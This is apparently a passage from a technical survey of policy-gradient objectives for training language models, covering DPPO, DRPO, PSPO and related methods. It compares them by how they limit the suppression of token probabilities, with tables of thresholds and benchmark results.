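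Two other papers build on TOPR, but neither establishes how well it works. *GEPO* (2025), which proposes a method for asynchronous training, uses TOPR as a baseline both with and without a KL penalty. SAPO also treats good and bad samples differently, but replaces clipping with a smooth curve.

### DPPO stops the push after a fixed loss of probability

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which limits the change in a token's probability instead of its ratio. In their example, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, just inside PPO's range, although the token has lost almost a fifth of the total probability.

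DPPO sets a bad sample's gradient to zero once the token has become less likely and its distance from the old policy exceeds a threshold δ. Measuring the distance over the whole vocabulary would need too much memory, so the standard version compares only the sampled token with all the others combined. The distance can be the absolute change in probability,

|π_old − π|

or the KL divergence for this two-way split,

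π_old·log(π_old/π) + (1 − π_old)·log((1 − π_old)/(1 − π))

The table shows the probability at which a bad sample stops pushing each token down in the running example.

| Token | Old probability | PPO, ε = 0.2 | DPPO, absolute change, δ = 0.15 | DPPO, KL, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| "but" | 0.09 | 0.072 | never | 0.026 |
| "yet" | 0.01 | 0.008 | never | 0.000025 |

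If the mask uses the absolute change in probability, a token whose old probability is below δ can never lose enough to trigger it. The token's objective is then r·A, which is highest at r = 0 when A is negative. The KL version stops the push on "yet" only after the token has lost 99.75 percent of its probability. For a token that starts at 0.001, it stops the push at a ratio of about 10⁻²², which is too low to protect the token in practice.

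### Which falls cause instability

Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 maths problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved at least some of the time, so a stable method should eventually solve all of them. With four updates per batch, training with the unclipped surrogate r·A collapsed, while DPPO remained stable and solved nearly every problem.

They then added the smallest restriction that would stabilize r·A, which was to block updates on badly scored tokens whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5. This affected at most 0.5 percent of updates. Training still collapsed with a looser threshold of 0.8.

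Only tokens that start with a probability of at least 0.5 can trigger this restriction, so it did not protect rare tokens. Suppressing rare tokens therefore did not cause the collapse by itself in this test. Qi and colleagues suggest that heavily penalizing a high-probability token can damage what the model has learned.

With a threshold of 0.5, the restriction worked when the old probability came from the inference engine that generated the answers, but failed when it came from the training engine. Some of the harmful gaps therefore probably came from disagreement between the engines. A barrier that used the training engine's probability as its denominator could miss these gaps.

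Capping the ratio's weight at 3 for all tokens made training collapse sooner, but the cap in TOPR improved stability. TOPR's cap limits the weight of the whole answer and applies only to bad answers. The cap of 3 applies to single tokens and also weakens good updates to rare tokens.

### Freeing rare tokens in both directions

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and removed the clipping limits for tokens whose probability under the old policy was below 0.1.

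| Limits removed for rare tokens | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Slowest improvement, along with removing only the upper limit |
| Upper only | High entropy, but no significant gain in speed |
| Lower only | Fast improvement at first, then a decline as entropy collapsed |
| Both | Fast and stable improvement |

Removing only the lower limit lets bad scores suppress rare tokens freely, while good scores can barely raise them. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that suppressing rare tokens can be harmful. Training remained stable when good scores could also raise rare tokens by large factors, so recovery through good samples may be an alternative to a barrier. A suppressed token can recover this way only if the model samples it again in a good answer.

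Many of the tokens that clipping protects are useful. In another GRPO run, the tokens in bad answers that most often reached the lower limit included "However", "Wait", "Thus" and "Since", as well as numbers and mathematical symbols. The model needs words like "Wait" to notice and correct its mistakes, but GRPO gives them a bad score whenever the final answer is wrong. Qi and colleagues object that clipping keeps the model from suppressing such tokens when they belong to faulty reasoning.

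In five larger experiments with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores on AIME competition problems. GRPO collapsed in one setting, and CISPO, which keeps the gradients of all tokens, collapsed in another. DPPO also did better than GRPO when a learned reward model scored open-ended answers. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, its length-adjusted win rate was 80.9 percent, compared with 77.1 percent for GRPO and 59.4 percent before training.

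The version of DPPO based on absolute change used δ = 0.2 in four of the five experiments. PPO's lower limit of 0.8 lets a token lose a fifth of its old probability, which is never more than 0.2. In those four runs, DPPO therefore let every token's probability fall at least as far as GRPO did, so its gains can't have come from stricter limits on how far bad scores could lower common tokens. They more likely came from the greater freedom it gave rare tokens.

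### A smooth version of DPPO

DPPO never pulls a token back, and its gradient changes abruptly at the threshold. DRPO, the variant of SPO's penalty described earlier, appeared in June 2026 as a smooth replacement for this mask. For a badly scored token that has become less likely, it multiplies the gradient of r·A by

1 − (π_old − π)/δ

With δ = 0.2, the weight for "so" falls from 1 at a probability of 0.90 to 0.5 at 0.80. Below DRPO's optimum of 0.70, the weight turns negative and the sample pushes the token's probability back up. For "yet", whose probability DRPO doesn't keep from reaching zero, the weight never falls below 0.95.

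Yao and colleagues tested DRPO in six settings, two of them with low-precision arithmetic, using models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters. DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of every other method in all six. GRPO and SPO were often unstable, especially at low precision. Unclipped r·A sometimes did well but deteriorated in three settings. With Qwen3-4B-Base, its accuracy fell from 25 to 17 percent.

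DRPO's reported δ of 12.5 makes these results hard to interpret. A probability can't change by more than 1, so according to the formula, the weight on every sample stayed between 0.92 and 1.08, and the push never reversed. That would make DRPO almost identical to unclipped r·A, which did much worse in some settings. Either training is very sensitive to this small difference, the runs varied by chance, or the code scales the penalty differently from the formula.

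Setting ε = 12.5 also affects the comparison with SPO. It moves SPO's optimum for a bad sample from r = 0.8 to r = 0, so we can infer little from the results about SPO with its usual setting.

Yao and colleagues also tested the logarithmic barrier r − 1 − log r, with a weight proportional to |A|. At their default setting, the barrier's optimum for a bad sample was r = 0.04. They tried several barrier weights on the 1.5B model, and DRPO did better than the barrier at every one.

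This is direct evidence that a barrier doesn't automatically improve language-model training. It is weaker evidence about whether barriers can prevent probability collapse, because with only four updates per batch, few ratios may have fallen far enough for the barrier to matter. The default barrier setting also put no upper limit on good samples, which could have caused some of the instability.

A further test applied a squared log-ratio penalty only to tokens outside DPPO's limit, and this also did worse than DRPO. But a token whose probability is below the limit can never cross it by losing probability, so the test left out the tokens that most need a barrier.

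### Probability smoothing rescales the push

Dwyer and colleagues replace clipping with Probability Smoothing Policy Optimization (PSPO), which mixes the current policy with the old one before calculating the ratio. With a mixing share α, the smoothed ratio is

(1 − α)·r + α

With α = 0.2, this smoothed ratio can't fall below 0.2, but the model's own probability for the token can still fall to zero. For A = −1, the surrogate is −1 at r = 1 and −0.2 at r = 0, so it is still highest when the token's probability is zero.

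PSPO's objective has slope (1 − α)·A in r everywhere, because the added α is a constant and has no gradient. PSPO therefore makes the same update as unclipped r·A with every advantage multiplied by 1 − α. In the idealized case, r falls to 0.012 by t = 100 instead of 0.010. Smoothing draws only the mixed policy inside the formula toward the old policy. Dwyer and colleagues argue that it differs from a lower learning rate because it draws the policy itself toward the old one, but their own derivation gives the ordinary gradient multiplied by 1 − α. An optimizer that rescales gradients, such as Adam, would cancel most of the effect of that factor.

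Their experiments are therefore best read as a comparison between clipped and unclipped training. They used small Qwen models, three seeds per method and answers of at most 128 tokens. The table shows percent accuracy after training on GSM8K and MATH together.

| Model | Test | Clipped GRPO | One update per batch | PSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K | 49.4 | 54.1 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH | 34.4 | 36.2 | 37.5 |
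| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 73.7 | 75.4 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 45.9 | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 70.3 | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B | MATH | 52.3 | 58.3 | 59.6 |

PSPO beat clipping in every row, by as much as 9.6 percentage points on the model with prior maths training. Clipping can evidently discard useful updates in short training runs. SAPO came within a point of PSPO on the maths model, with 79.2 percent on GSM8K and 59.3 percent on MATH. These results don't measure whether PSPO kept sampled tokens from collapsing, and its formula gives no reason to expect that it would. On heavily reused data, PSPO should have the same weaknesses as unclipped r·A.

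### How the approaches compare

The table compares these methods with those from earlier sections. WAPO leaves out bad answers, μ-GRPO removes a bad answer once one of its tokens has collapsed, and LGPO skips answers that are already likely under the model. ANO pulls ratios back with a bounded force. Reference resets repeatedly replace the reference policy with the latest policy.

The second column gives the force on log r for a bad sample with A = −1 at r = 0.01. A negative force pushes the probability further down. Any clipping limit or target ratio is set to 0.8, DRPO uses δ = 0.2, and β is the weight of the K3 penalty.

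| Approach | Force at r = 0.01 | Does the bad sample pull the token back? | Do bad samples still teach? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A·log π | −1 | No | Yes, at full strength | Runaway suppression on reused data |
| r·A or PSPO | About −0.01 | No | Yes, but less as r falls | No lower limit on the probability |
| TOPR | −0.01, using the whole answer's ratio | No | Until the whole answer is unlikely | Sensitive to the share of right answers |
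| PPO clipping | 0 | No | Until r = 0.8 | Other samples can lower the ratio further |
| DPPO, absolute change | −0.01 for "yet", 0 for "so" | No | Until the probability has fallen by δ | Rare tokens can disappear |
| DRPO | −0.01 for "yet", +0.035 for "so" | Only if it was common | Until the probability has fallen by δ | Rare tokens can disappear |
| SPO, ANO or BPO | +0.01 to +0.04 | Yes, weakly | Until r = 0.8 | Other samples can overpower the pull |
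| Logarithmic barrier | +3.95 | Yes | Until r = 0.8 | A strong enough outside push still wins |
| Squared log-ratio | +16.5 | Yes | Until r = 0.8 | Slower removal of bad actions |
| MARS | +178 | Yes | Until r = 0.8 | Overshoot after a sudden fall |
| K3 with a fixed reference | About +99β | Yes, if β is large enough | Yes | Noisy updates and a permanent bias |
| WAPO | 0 | No | No | Loses what wrong answers could teach |
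| μ-GRPO | −0.01, then 0 below r = 0.0001 | No | Until one token collapses | Allows a very large fall first |
| LGPO | −1, or 0 if the answer is likely | No | Only in less likely answers | Full push on rare tokens |
| Reference resets | Depends on the penalty | Only toward the latest reference | Yes | Repeated wrong scores remove good answers |
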